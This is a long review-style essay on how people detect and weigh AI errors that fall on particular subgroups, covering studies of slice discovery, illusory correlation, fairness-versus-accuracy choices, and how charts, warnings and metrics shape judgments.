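The 100 typical photographs were mostly easy ones. The model found the broccoli in 88% of them but in only 58% of all the broccoli photographs, so photographs matching almost any specific description would look bad by comparison. The order of the three columns stayed the same throughout, and Domino was significantly better than random errors under every method. PlaneSpot's advantage over random errors could have been due to chance. The exact percentages deserve little weight because they come from 15 students, each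 supplying several hypotheses.

The results for random errors come closest to the situation of a reviewer without special software. Those students saw 20 photographs side by side with every error marked, while a reviewer checking 100 of model A's outputs would meet about four errors and have to recognise them unaided. Even with that help, most of the students' hypotheses were wrong.

The students' descriptions were no more likely to be correct when they fitted more of the photographs (the rank correlation was 0.06), although many developers of these algorithms had assumed that a slice is useful if people can easily say what its photographs share. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all the hypotheses from the algorithms' slices. The students did find the algorithms' slices easier to describe than random errors, and their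 descriptions fitted about 13 photographs on average, compared with 8.8 for random errors.

Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the algorithms look for errors. Suppose a model misses the giraffe in 20% of all giraffe photographs, and also in 20% of the 200 that have a zebra nearby. Those 200 photographs include 40 misses, and an algorithm could put 20 of them into one slice. A reader would see 20 missed giraffes beside zebras and wrongly conclude that zebras confuse the model. The slice leaves out the 160 photographs with zebras in which the model found the giraffe, and the reader would need those to see the mistake.

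The students also often disagreed with one another. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the algorithms' 40 slices, and all three disagreed on 30%. A team that relies on one person's reading could spend months collecting photographs of the wrong thing. Several students asked to see more photographs, and one wanted to search the dataset for others that fitted the description, to test the guess. The researchers did something similar, and a developer could do the same before acting on a guess.

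### Seeing a failing group that is not there

Research on stereotypes predicts that people will overestimate failures in small groups. In *Illusory Correlation in Interpersonal Perception*, Hamilton and Gifford (1976) gave students 39 statements about people's behaviour, 26 about members of group A and 13 about members of group B. Both groups had nine good behaviours for every four bad ones, so neither group was worse. Afterwards, the students attributed about 52% of the bad behaviour to group B, when its real share was 33%. In a second experiment, good behaviour was rarer, and students attributed too much of it to group B.

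Hamilton and Gifford called this an illusory correlation. They argued that a rare event in a rare group is doubly distinctive, so people remember it better. Fiedler argued in 1991 that the effect can occur without better memory for rare events. People learn a group's record less well from few examples, and their estimates drift towards an even split, which makes a small group with a mostly good record look worse than it is. On either account, a reviewer of model B, which treats everyone alike, might conclude that it fails the 5% group.

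The AI studies fit this prediction poorly, but none of them really tests it. Participants who looked at skewed training data noticed too little, but the pattern ran through the whole set, so there was no rare event in a small group to notice. Chen and Sundar's participants reacted to only two errors, which is closer to noticing too much, but they saw equal numbers of Black and white faces, and the AI was wrong half the time. Johnson's students often named groups as failing that were not, but the task required them to name one for every set of photographs. So people seem to overlook a failing group when nothing prompts them to look for one, and to name the wrong group when asked for one.

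Hamilton and Gifford also told their students which group each person belonged to, but AI outputs seldom come with such a label. Reviewers are therefore more likely to raise false alarms about features they can see at a glance, such as skin colour or language, and to miss failures tied to features that are harder to see, such as the make of a scanner. An experiment could test this by giving reviewers a few hundred outputs from a fair system and a few hundred from a biased one, with the group feature visible to half the reviewers. It would measure both false alarms and misses, as Jakob and colleagues did with pay decisions.

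### How professionals search

Data scientists have better tools than lay people, but many of them improvise when they search for subgroups. *Divisi* (2025) asked 13 data scientists to explore a survey of airline passengers with new software for finding subgroups, first to explain why passengers were dissatisfied and then to find where a model made errors. Nine had looked at subgroups in earlier projects, but none had used software made for the purpose, and five mentioned writing their own filters by hand. One said this meant exploring only the features that already seemed interesting.

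The software's results often contradicted what participants expected. Four thought that flight delays would matter most to dissatisfied passengers, but other features, such as the Wi-Fi and online boarding, appeared far more often in the results. When participants examined the model's errors, eight noticed that it often misjudged customers outside the loyalty programme, and seven noticed that it misjudged people who had given several neutral ratings. A fairness checklist would not include these groups. Five participants wondered whether some of the patterns were due to chance. The software could not determine this, although it did set aside part of the data to reduce false discoveries. The sessions lasted about an hour, and nobody did the task without the software, so the study does not show how much participants would have found on their own.

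Searches of medical images also find groups that a standard list would miss. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, studied a model that looks for enlarged hearts in a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. The model's accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded information, as in a conventional analysis, and from 61% to 90% across groups that software discovered. Software that can draw its own boundaries will tend to find wider gaps than fixed categories do, so the comparison somewhat favours it. Still, the researchers could often explain the discovered groups from information about the patients, how the images were taken or the model itself. They also showed that the groups could help reduce the model's bias.

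The more combinations of features a search tries, the more often one will look bad by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), which audits the failures of language models, treats the groups that such a search returns only as candidates. In one test of questions about long texts, a search found a group with a 93% error rate. The group was made up of questions on shorter texts that had few names and shared many words with the question. According to the audit, a long list of conditions like this does not show that each one helps to explain the errors. Reviewers would also struggle to say what such a group was, let alone who might be harmed.

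Software also can't find failures that the test data barely contains, a limit that *GH-ESD* (2025) acknowledges in its own method for images. It proposes combining automatic search with the knowledge of people who understand the setting. A radiographer may know, for example, that portable scanners produce poor images of patients who can't sit up, even if the test set includes only three such patients.

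Evaluations of newer slice discovery methods often leave people out. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses data in which the researchers already know the failing groups. It takes the ten most typical examples from each slice the software finds and counts how many belong to the known group that the slice matches best. A method can get a perfect score without anyone working out what the ten examples share, the step where Johnson's students often went wrong. A hospital that buys such software will still need a clinician to name the group, and then enough new scans from that group, including ones the AI read correctly, to check whether the clinician is right.

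## How people weigh a group's failures against a better average

A reader who can see the group results still has to decide how much they matter. In the worked example, choosing model A means 125 more errors on the 5% group but 65 fewer overall. No experiment seems to have offered exactly that choice, but several have asked people to weigh a group gap against average performance, or one kind of error against another. Most participants were lay people in the United States, and they disagreed a good deal.

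### An equal model and a better-paying one

The investment experiment by Gaba and colleagues is the most detailed, because each of its 1,326 participants chose between two models 48 times. One model in each pair returned the same to men and women, either 50% or 10%. The other returned more to one gender, and its average return was 10 or 20 percentage points higher. The researchers varied the size of the gap between the genders and which gender got the higher return. Some participants invested for themselves and others for a client whose gender they did not know.

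| How often people chose the equal model | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| For themselves, when the other model favoured their gender | 26.1% | 17.3% |
| For themselves, when the other model disfavoured their gender | 68.5% | 49.6% |
| For a client, when the other model favoured the participant's gender | 41.6% | 35.0% |
| For a client, when the other model disfavoured the participant's gender | 58.4% | 41.7% |
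| All choices | 48.7% | 35.9% |

For people investing their own money, the direction of the gap mattered more than the chooser's gender, shifting women's choices by 42 points and men's by 32. Much of this is probably self-interest, since someone who would get 50% from the equal model and 40% from the other would prefer the equal model even without caring about fairness. The top row is a better measure of concern for fairness, because there the equal model was always worse for the chooser. About a quarter of women's choices and a sixth of men's still went to it.

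The direction of the gap should not have mattered when participants chose for clients, who could have been of either gender, yet it shifted women's choices by 17 points and men's by 7. Participants may have pictured a client like themselves, or minded unfairness to their own gender more. The client choices also don't clearly show a preference for fairness, because not knowing the client's gender made the unequal model a gamble. For example, the equal model might return 50% for certain, while the unequal model returned 40% or 80% depending on the client's gender. A cautious adviser could prefer the equal model just to avoid that risk.

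Participants who were neither men nor women had the least personal interest in the gap, since none of the figures described them. In one part of the experiment, 93 of them invested for themselves, and 64.6% of their choices went to the equal model, compared with 56.0% for women and 41.5% for men. This group is small, and some of its members said they had based their choices on their sex at birth.

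In some pairs, the equal model returned 50% to everyone, while the other returned 50% to one gender and 70% to the other. Choosing the equal model helped nobody and took money from the better-paid gender, but participants chose it 33.9% of the time. Philosophers call this levelling down, and many regard it as an objection to valuing equality for its own sake. In one case from a follow-up experiment with 410 people, the unequal model returned 55% to one gender and 65% to the other, so both did better than under the equal model's 50%. Participants still chose the equal model 25.7% of the time.

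When the unequal model's figures for the two genders were 35% and 85% instead, that share rose to 58.0%. The average was 60% in both cases, so participants were reacting either to the wider gap or to the worse-off gender falling below 50%, and the experiment cannot separate the two. The 35% and 85% case is closer to the worked example, where the group does much worse under model A than under model B.

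### Working out the average or the difference

Participants explained 16 of their 48 choices in their own words, and two of the researchers sorted the explanations into seven categories. People using "average" compared the models' mean returns, while those using "delta" compared the gaps between men's and women's returns. "Self-profit" meant picking the model that had paid the chooser's own gender more, and "reliability" meant picking the one that seemed safe or consistent. Some people relied on "personal beliefs", such as a made-up reason why a model favoured one gender. "Misaligned" explanations contradicted the choice, and the last category was "indifferent".

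Average return and delta, the gap between genders, are calculated from the same four numbers but can rank two models differently. A model that returns 40% to one gender and 80% to the other has an average 10 points higher than the equal model's, but its gap is 40 points larger. Women used delta more often than men did, which probably accounts for part of their stronger preference for the equal model. People investing for themselves relied more on self-profit, while those investing for a client relied more on delta and average. Participants who did better on a short test of quantitative reasoning chose the equal model less often, perhaps because they were more willing to calculate averages, which the screen never showed.

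Both calculations can mislead when one group is small. Men and women counted equally, so a participant could find the overall accuracy by averaging the two groups' accuracies. Doing that with model A's 97% and 70% gives 83.5%, far below its true overall accuracy of 95.65%, and wrongly makes model B look far better overall. Delta measures only the gap between groups, so it would rank a model that is 60% accurate on everybody above model A, which is more accurate on both the majority and the small group.

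The experiment probably understates the pull of the average in ordinary reports, where the overall score is often the headline. It also defined inequality as unequal returns, not unequal error rates. A man who earns 40% when women earn 80% has still made money, while a patient whose cancer the AI misses has been harmed, and people may be less tolerant of that. The participants were lay people who received the same pay whatever they chose. (The paper also reports that people were 3.25 times more likely to choose the equal model for a client, but its percentages put the difference at only about 44% to 40%.)

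### When the price of equality is accuracy

People leaned further towards the better average in a survey that described the trade-off in words, reported in *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026). Each of the 777 US participants considered an automated system for prison sentencing, mortgages, health insurance or hiring. One question asked them to choose among four systems, ranging from one that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct to one that favoured nobody but was highly incorrect. For sentencing, 80% of participants chose one of the two more accurate systems, compared with 78% for insurance, 75% for mortgages and 68% for hiring. The most popular system for every purpose was the one with the strongest bias.

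However, the question was tilted against equality. Few people think of hair colour as grounds for serious discrimination, and the researchers chose "favoring" to avoid a more negative word. The equal system was also highly incorrect for everybody, so even people who weren't brunettes might well have done better under the biased one. Participants also had no neutral option.

When reducing bias meant risking privacy, people's choices depended on what the system was deciding. To reduce bias, 76% of participants in the hiring scenario and 63% in the sentencing scenario accepted a moderate or high risk that an employee could find out whose sensitive data had trained the system. For mortgages and insurance, most people (60% and 54%) protected privacy and accepted the bias. No scenario had a majority that chose fairness over accuracy. Many participants saw no conflict between those two, and described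 an unfair decision as an inaccurate one.

Patients also give performance the most weight. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash and to choose between pairs of clinic visits in which an AI would make the first diagnosis. The visits varied randomly in six features. People were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the AI outperformed specialists than if it did worse than a general practitioner. They were 11.9 points more likely to choose a visit if the AI's training data was representative of the US population than if they had no information about the data.

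Respondents who learned that the data were disproportionately white, male and wealthy were no less likely to choose the visit than those who learned nothing about the data. They may have assumed that undescribed data would also be skewed, though readers rarely treat missing information as a bad sign. Or they may not have connected skewed data with worse results for anybody, which may also have happened in Chen, Jang and Sundar's experiments. The survey cannot distinguish these explanations, and a description of training data is weaker information than a result for each group. A respondent who reads that an AI beats specialists will naturally assume that this applies to their own rash.

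### Which errors people want to be equal

Accuracy combines mistakes that do different kinds of harm, and people care about which kind falls unequally across groups. In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) asked 502 US crowd workers to compare two models that could decide whether defendants got bail. Each participant saw one of six trade-offs, with either Black or white defendants at a disadvantage, which made 12 conditions of about 40 people. The most relevant trade-off here was between equal accuracy and equal false positive rates. Participants were told that false positives were defendants mistakenly denied bail.

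| | Mistakenly denied bail, group 1 / group 2 | Accuracy, group 1 / group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model with equal false positives | 35% / 35% | 53% / 79% |
| Model with equal accuracy | 45% / 24% | 61% / 61% |

More than half of participants preferred the model with equal false positives (56.8% when Black defendants were at a disadvantage and 53.7% when white defendants were). Only 18.2% and 14.6%, respectively, preferred the model with equal accuracy, and the rest were unsure. Most participants therefore accepted a 26-point gap in accuracy as long as the system wrongly locked up both groups equally often. The figures for the equal-accuracy model, which had unequal false positives, come from real data on COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool that courts have used. Harrison and colleagues suggest that public anger about COMPAS may be partly because it has equal accuracy rather than equal false positives,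 which participants preferred.

Participants may also have preferred the model with equal false positives because it is more accurate on average. If the two groups are the same size, it is 66% accurate overall and the other model 61%, while both mistakenly deny bail to almost the same proportion of people. Harrison and colleagues had to invent the unequal accuracy figures because no real model produced them. Participants could have picked the model with equal false positives for either its accuracy or its equal treatment, so the result does not measure how much accuracy anyone would give up for equal treatment.

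Nine of the 12 conditions produced no significant preference, and in each of those at least 24.4% of participants favoured each side. Harrison and colleagues warn developers against settling such a trade-off by polling the public, since either choice would leave many people unhappy. However, an earlier paper, *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (Srivastava, Heidari and Krause, 2019), found that participants preferred each group to receive favourable predictions equally often. Its models had similar accuracy, so participants did not have to give up average performance, and the two studies displayed the figures differently.

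Some people were also dissatisfied when errors were equal across groups. In the bail experiment, 39% of participants rated at least one model as largely free of bias but still not fair. One thought that mistakenly denying bail to 35% of defendants was too much, even if it happened equally to both races. A worst-group score reflects this complaint better than the gap between groups does, because it shows how badly the system can perform as well as how unevenly.

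Participants could also say whether they would rather have a human judge than either model. In the two conditions that traded off false positives against accuracy, 65.9% and 80.5% said they would. If participants could only have chosen between the two models, most of them would have been recorded as supporting a model when they preferred a human judge. Buyers comparing two bids face the same restriction unless they can also choose neither.

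### Keeping a gap that was already there

Reviewers sometimes know how well a system did for each group before anyone tried to close the gap. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*. They recruited participants through MIT mailing lists and graduate dormitories and through LinkedIn groups on data science, so the sample was closer to developers than to the general public. The 28 questions described a system for detecting cancer in two races, called only A and B. Most questions gave the accuracy of a model trained only on Race A and of one trained only on Race B, and most also compared the amount of training data for each race.

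Respondents then rated the fairness of three possible final systems from 1 to 7. If the separate models were 88% and 78% accurate, the first system was 88% accurate for both races, the second 83% for both, and the third 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B. The first system is as accurate as the third for Race A and ten points more accurate for Race B.

When the separate models were equally accurate, respondents rated the two equal systems as fairer than the unequal one. When respondents saw no separate results, they rated the most accurate equal system as fairest. But when the separate results differed by 10 points, the system that kept the gap got the highest average rating, whichever race was ahead and whether the accuracies were high or low. Its lead over the system in the middle was statistically significant. In three of four comparisons, its lead over the system that raised the weaker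 group met only a looser standard, under which chance alone would produce such a difference up to one time in ten. In the fourth, the lead did not meet that standard either.

The sample is also a weakness. Of the 380 people who started the survey, 186 never finished, and the researchers dropped another 109 for rushing, giving nearly identical scores throughout or answering repeated questions inconsistently. That left 85 people aged 21 to 42, most of whom rated their knowledge of machine learning above the midpoint of the scale. The statistical tests were meant for separate groups of people, although each respondent had rated all three systems. Respondents also rated fairness without choosing a system, so someone could think it fair to leave Race B at 78% and still want the hospital to install the system that reached 88%.

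### Anchoring or a belief that the gap is legitimate

Tong and colleagues suggest that respondents judged each system by how far it departed from the separate results, an example of what psychologists call anchoring, the pull of an initial figure. Respondents may also have taken the separate results as evidence about the disease. If a model built only for Race B reached just 78%, they may have reasoned, perhaps cancer is harder to detect in Race B and a gap in the final system is nobody's fault. Tong and colleagues think both explanations apply, and the questions about training data allow a rough test.

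If people were only anchoring, the amount of data should make no difference. The system that kept the gap had the highest average rating under all four descriptions of the data, even when Race A did better and had 20 times as much data. But a gap looks most like an avoidable fault of data collection when the race with more data also does better, so a belief that the gap is legitimate should weaken there. It seems to have done so, because the differences between the three systems were no longer significant in that case. When the race with more data did worse, which is hard to blame on a shortage of data, the system that kept the gap scored significantly higher than the others in three of four comparisons.

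So the results fit a mixture, with the baseline setting the general preference and beliefs about the cause adjusting it. The evidence for the adjustment is thin, because a significant result in one case and a non-significant one in another do not establish that the two cases differ, and Tong and colleagues report no direct test of that. Nor is this anchoring in its purest form, where the first number is irrelevant. The accuracy of a model trained on one race does tell a reader something about how hard the task is for that race. A better test would keep the 88% and 78% but state the cause outright, for example that a laboratory had mislabelled many of Race B's scans. Anchoring would survive that explanation, but a belief that the gap was legitimate should not. (Whether a gap is evidence of unfairness in the first place is a separate matter, which depends partly on how common the disease is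 in each group.)

When the groups are real, people also bring their own beliefs about who deserves what. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, ran two experiments on hiring and bail with 1,193 people. They told some participants that an algorithm prioritised groups that had historically faced discrimination, and others that it prioritised historically favoured groups or treated everyone equally. People of all political leanings approved of equal treatment and condemned favouring the privileged, but they disagreed about favouring the marginalised. In hiring, liberals rated it as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives rated it as badly as favouring the privileged. In bail decisions, the disagreement was between racial minorities and the racial majority. Lima and colleagues traced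 these disagreements to different views about which groups, if any, are marginalised.

They also tried to change those views by having some participants first read two paragraphs explaining that the hiring or bail system had long treated certain groups unjustly. This made no difference to what participants thought of the algorithm that favoured those groups. The study was about who gets priority, not accuracy, so it is only indirect evidence, but it gives reason to doubt that a sentence in a report about the cause of a gap would do much to change how readers judge the gap. Tong's respondents had only the data to go on, because the label "Race A" gave them no history to consider.

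Another possibility is that people see closing a gap between groups as special treatment. Morse, Teodorescu and Bart (2024), in *Perceptions of Algorithmic Criteria*, described a hiring algorithm to 575 full-time US workers in one of four ways. Workers rated it as fairer than an algorithm with no stated fairness rule only when it ignored characteristics such as age, gender and race, and not when it equalised results between groups. Statisticians tend to make the opposite judgment, because an algorithm that never sees race can still infer it from other information, such as an address. If reviewers share the workers' view, a developer who reports having closed a gap may be judged less favourably than one who reports never having used race.

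### The same errors from a person and from a model

A bank or hospital considering a model already has people doing the job, and their errors may also fall unevenly across groups. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, tested whether people judge human and algorithmic errors alike. Each of 179 US crowd workers saw ten loan applicants, five men and five women, with a prediction of whether each would repay and then the true outcome. Half the participants believed that a credit analyst had made the predictions, and half that a statistical model had. In every version, four of the ten predictions were wrong, all of them rejections of people who went on to repay. Those four people were two men and two women in the unbiased version, and all women in the biased version.

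The biased and unbiased versions of the assessor both scored 60% overall. The biased version was right about every man but only one woman in five, while the unbiased version was right about three in five of each. Participants did not see separate scores for men and women, but they rated the fairness of each prediction after it was made and rated the assessor as a whole at the end.

Participants judged the model more harshly than the analyst for identical predictions. The model's final ratings were lower by 0.33 standard deviations for fairness and 0.53 for whether a bank should use it, which are small to moderate differences. The ratings did not detectably differ before the first error. After it, the model's ratings fell further than the analyst's in the biased version, by 0.43 standard deviations for fairness and 0.71 for performance, but not significantly further in the unbiased version.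 A biased analyst's final ratings were about the same as an unbiased model's.

Participants' comments show the same leniency. Of the comments that the researchers could classify, 24% of those on the model mentioned unfairness, compared with 9% of those on the analyst. One person pointed out that the model had never predicted that a woman would repay. Two people who had seen the analyst reject every woman called the analyst fair.

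Mok and colleagues conclude that biased errors widen the difference in how people judge humans and models. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that people judge the model more harshly in general. If ratings dropped only because of the first error, participants had little evidence of a pattern, since one wrongly rejected woman looks the same in both versions. Each of the four conditions had only about 45 people. By chance, the model condition had a higher share of women (57%) than the analyst condition (35%). The researchers found that men and women gave similar ratings, but Gaba's results suggest that they may weigh unfairness differently.

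Harrison's participants gave reasons for trusting a judge over a model, mainly that a judge can consider each case individually. But a judge might also be less accurate or more biased, and the survey gave no error rates for judges, so participants were comparing a model with known faults to a person whose faults hadn't been measured. Organisations make the same comparison when they evaluate a model by subgroup but have never evaluated the staff whose decisions it would replace. In the loan experiment, people saw identical records for the human and the model, and still rated the model lower.

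## How the layout and wording of results change judgments

People who compare a group's results with an average also react to how the figures are presented. A report's author decides whether to show numbers or bars, whether to add a warning, which scores to put side by side and where to put the overall score. Experiments on these choices have mostly used lay people, and the effects range from large to none. The placement of the overall score has the least evidence, although many reports put it first.

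### Text or bars

Gaba and colleagues described the investment models in text to half of their 1,326 participants and showed bar charts to the other half. Both groups saw the same returns, but those who read the text chose the model with equal returns for men and women much more often. The researchers then ran two smaller experiments, one with more versions of the text and charts and one with warning labels.

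| Experiment | Format | Choices that went to the equal model |
|---|---|---|
| First (1,326 people) | Text | 49.8% |
| | Bar chart | 34.8% |
| Second (410 people) | Text, eight phrasings | 41.0% |
| | Bar chart, four styles | 42.7% |
| Third (209 people) | Bar chart, no warning | 38.0% |
| | Bar chart, warning on the unequal model | 54.2% |
| | Bar chart, warning on the equal model | 25.4% |

They had predicted the first result. They argued that printed numbers make it easy to subtract one figure from another, while a chart draws the eye to the tallest bar, which in every pair belonged to the unequal model. Participants also gave self-interested reasons more often when they saw charts, so the researchers suggested that people look for the bar for their own gender.

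These two ideas predict different things when the unequal model disfavoured the chooser's own gender. People who followed the bar for their own gender would often have chosen the equal model, so charts should have made that choice more common. But people chose the equal model 45.8% of the time with charts and 63.3% with text. This result fits better with the idea that people are drawn to the tallest bar, whichever gender it represents.

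The second experiment undermines both ideas. Using frequencies instead of percentages, horizontal bars, or a pink-and-blue colour scheme made little difference. Neither did switching from text to charts, which now favoured charts by 1.8 points. Gaba and colleagues reply that the two experiments are not comparable, because the first covered a range of gaps between men and women and the second only two, with the unequal model returning either 55% and 65% or 35% and 85%. That may explain the discrepancy, but it would limit the benefit of text to middling gaps or to the low-return pairs that the second experiment left out. Although nobody recorded where participants looked, an 85% bar beside a 35% one ought to draw the eye as strongly as any, yet charts did no harm there on average.

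The significance tests exaggerate how much the data can show. For the second experiment, the researchers used bootstrapping. They drew 100 random samples from their own participants, allowing the same person to be picked more than once, and recalculated the result for each sample. The spread of those 100 results is a reasonable guide to how much a figure could vary by chance. But they then ran a test that treated each resampled percentage as a fresh observation, about 9,600 in all, and got p < 0.001 for a 1.8-point difference between two groups of about 205 people. Using 1,000 resamples would have made the test statistic roughly ten times as large without adding any participants.

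A crude alternative is to count each person as having made only one choice. This is too strict, since everyone made many, but it avoids treating the choices of 410 people as thousands of independent ones. On that basis, the margin of error for the difference between text and charts is about 5.5 points either way in the first experiment and about 9.5 in the second. The first experiment's 15-point difference is well outside its margin, so it is probably real for the pairs that people saw. The second experiment's 1.8-point difference could easily be due to chance.

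### Other kinds of chart

Text can make readers more lenient than charts do. In *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, Van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) asked 80 US crowd workers which facts about a person an algorithm should use to predict reoffending or loan default. Some read text summaries and others saw scatterplots with a dot for each person. After excluding five people who had misunderstood the instructions, the researchers found that those who read text were more willing overall to let the algorithm use a fact.

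The average combines opposite effects. Text made people more accepting of facts such as the size of the loan but less accepting of age, which participants could view by race, sex or region. In the lending scenario, the researchers' statistical model implies that text roughly doubled the odds of accepting a financial fact and more than halved the odds of accepting age. In the reoffending scenario, the effect of text on age almost disappeared. These finer results are shaky because there were fewer than 40 people for each format.

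Some of the difference may come from confusion. Participants who saw scatterplots split by outcome, such as repaid and unpaid loans, were the least confident in their decisions, and one called the graphs "incredibly difficult for me to decipher". They were also judging an algorithm's inputs rather than its results for each group. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that text generally makes readers care more about groups.

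A chart's design can also change how much people trust the same model. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed 818 non-experts charts that explain a single loan decision by showing how much each fact about the applicant counted. The better a chart helped people understand a biased model, the more bias they saw in it and the less they trusted it. Stating each fact's effect explicitly and removing visual clutter both helped people detect bias.

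Making the model fairer raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations. Redesigning the chart so that people saw less bias in the same model raised trust by 0.19, with little change in how well they understood it. Both effects are modest, and a chart about one applicant is very different from a table of group results. But a vendor who measures only customers' trust could redesign the chart, leave the model biased, and still get over two-fifths of the trust gained by making the model fairer.

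### Warning labels

In the third investment experiment, some charts had the warning "This robot is unfair to a specific gender" above one of the models. Gaba and colleagues put it above the unequal model in some pairs and above the equal model in others. Each participant saw both kinds of pair, along with charts that had no warning.

A correct warning raised the equal model's share of choices by 16 percentage points, slightly more than text did in the first experiment. A false warning lowered it by 13 points, even though the bars for men and women were the same height, which contradicted the warning. The researchers again tested these differences on resampled data, but both also hold up under the stricter check, which gives margins of error of about nine points.

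People may have trusted words over bars. They may also have reasonably assumed that whoever wrote the warning knew something that wasn't in the chart, which covered only past returns to men and women. A model can be unfair in other ways. Some may have taken the warning as a hint about which answer the researchers wanted. All three explanations would apply to a real report too, since readers seldom know why a warning is there or who decided to include it.

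The effect could be larger outside the laboratory. Participants saw the same sentence attached to both fair and unfair models, which gave attentive ones a reason to stop believing it that a buyer who sees a warning in a single report doesn't have. A warning may also make a competing model without one look as if someone had checked it and found it sound, which matters if only the most candid developers publish warnings. Gaba and colleagues advise designers to use warnings only after consulting widely on when and how.

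Participants who saw a correct warning still chose the unequal model 46% of the time. The warning did not specify which gender was worse off or by how much, though participants could read that from the chart. A more specific warning for model A might state that it is wrong for 30% of people in the group and 3% of everyone else. The experiment does not show whether a specific warning works better than a vague one, but readers could at least check a specific one against the results.

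The default card in *Evaluation Cards*, meant for regulators and other non-technical readers, summarises each benchmark in three fields: what it measures, its main caveat and whom it is for. The policy people interviewed for the project all wanted clear takeaways, because they have little time to piece together technical results. Interviewees generally liked the cards, and one called the time saved "huge". The interviews show what busy readers want, but not whether a failing group would appear in the caveat field, or whether a reader who saw it there would decide differently.

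### Group scores side by side

In the investment experiments, people had to work out the gap between men and women for themselves. In *Help or Hinder?*, Shrestha, Cachel and colleagues (2023) tested whether it helps to calculate such gaps for people. They asked 200 people, recruited online, to fairly combine three rankings of 30 students, in maths, reading and writing, to award scholarships. Everyone could see each student's race and position. Half also saw scores for how favourably each ranking treated each of five races, drawn side by side with a line marking equal treatment.

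| Correct answers | Without group scores | With group scores |
|---|---|---|
| Which races does the maths ranking favour? | 23% | 84% |
| Which of the three rankings is the most unfair? | 40% | 83% |
| Which ranking favours white students most? | 81% | 97% |

The scores made the least difference when the question named the group to look at. On the first question, the maths ranking favoured two races, white and Native, and most participants without scores found only one. People who search AI outputs for failing groups have similar trouble when nobody names a group to check. A few participants without scores did the sums by hand, and one noted that all the white students but only 28.5% of the Black students were in the top half of a ranking.

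However, the comparison makes the scores look more useful than they are, because the researchers used the same scores to define the correct answers, so half the participants could read the answer off the screen. All the participants also knew that the task was about bias, whereas a buyer skimming a report may not be looking for it.

Participants who saw fairness scores built fairer combined rankings than those who didn't. Unfairness averaged 0.15 with scores and 0.31 without, on a scale where 0 is perfect equality, and the rankings stayed about as close to the original three. But the group with scores also had a slider that made an algorithm produce a fairer ranking, so the difference can't be attributed to the scores alone. Some participants relied on these aids without much thought. One wrote, "Fairness threshold [of] 1 seems to do the job?" Others used the fairness scores to judge which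 rankings were most alike, although a separate display showed this directly.

Shrestha and colleagues warn designers that people tend to rely on whatever measure is on display. A reviewer shown a table of accuracy by race might likewise find no gap and stop looking, even if the system performs poorly with old scanners.

### Whether readers understand the measure

A score beside each group is useful only to readers who know what it measures. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) tested whether non-experts understand definitions of fairness by presenting them as rules for a hiring manager. The first and simplest rule was that men's and women's shares of job offers should match their shares of applicants. A group of 147 US adults, chosen to resemble the population in education and ethnicity, answered nine questions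 about this rule or a similar one for awards and got 6.2 right on average.

In a second survey, 349 people each saw one of four rules. The first was the simple rule. The second required equal false negative rates, so that the manager would reject the same share of qualified men as of qualified women. The third required equal false positive rates, so that the manager would make offers to the same share of unqualified men as of unqualified women. The fourth required both. The average score was 53%, and guessing would have scored nearly as high because seven of the nine questions had only two possible answers.

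People who saw the false negative rule scored 11 points lower than those who saw the simple one, and people with a university degree scored 14 points higher than those who had not finished high school. The typical participant agreed that they were confident they could apply the rule, but in the second survey this confidence was unrelated to their scores. So a developer may learn very little by asking readers whether they understood a report.

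The scores are rough. Answers to some questions were inconsistent with the rest, and the researchers dropped the worst questions for each rule. That left only four for the false negative rule and seven or eight for the others, so the comparison between rules rests partly on different questions. False negatives may also be harder to understand in hiring than in a setting such as tumour detection, because several participants could not see why a manager would turn down a qualified applicant.

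Participants who understood a rule less well tended to object to it less. The link was weak in the second survey (a correlation of 0.11) and clearer in the first, where people who disagreed with the rule averaged 7.0 correct answers and those who agreed averaged 5.5. Saha and colleagues worry that the people least able to follow a fairness claim may also be the least likely to protest. Understanding a rule may also make its drawbacks clearer, for example that the simple rule can stop a manager from choosing only the best-qualified applicants. Either way, a lack of complaints about a published group gap is poor evidence that readers find the gap acceptable.

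### Where the overall score goes

The central question is whether a prominent overall score makes people give less weight to a failing group. Testing this requires showing people the same group results with and without that score, which no published experiment appears to have done. Gaba's participants never saw an average, and Shrestha's saw no measure of an AI system's accuracy.

The closest test used reports about people rather than AI systems. *MindBridge* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI tool that analyses how someone talks and reports on their speech and language patterns, for research on cognitive health. The researchers showed ten adults two fictional cases in three formats. One gave only an overall score, one broke it down into five dimensions, and one explained what the speech sample showed, and its limits, before giving the score. Nine ranked the last format highest.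 All ten said the score alone was the most likely to make readers fixate and overreact.

Those are predictions about how readers would behave, from people who had just compared all three reports and could see what the shortest one lacked. The preferred format also changed both the wording and the order, so people's preference for it may have had nothing to do with where the score was. Even with that format, some participants still drew conclusions about a person's general cognitive ability from one sample of speech.

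There also seem to be no eye-tracking or reading-time studies of model cards. *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) came closest. It interviewed 30 people, first experts and then analysts without machine-learning expertise, as they thought aloud while using standard and interactive cards. People thinking aloud to an interviewer probably read more carefully than a buyer with ten bids to get through. The interviews can show what confuses readers, but not how many would ever reach the group results.

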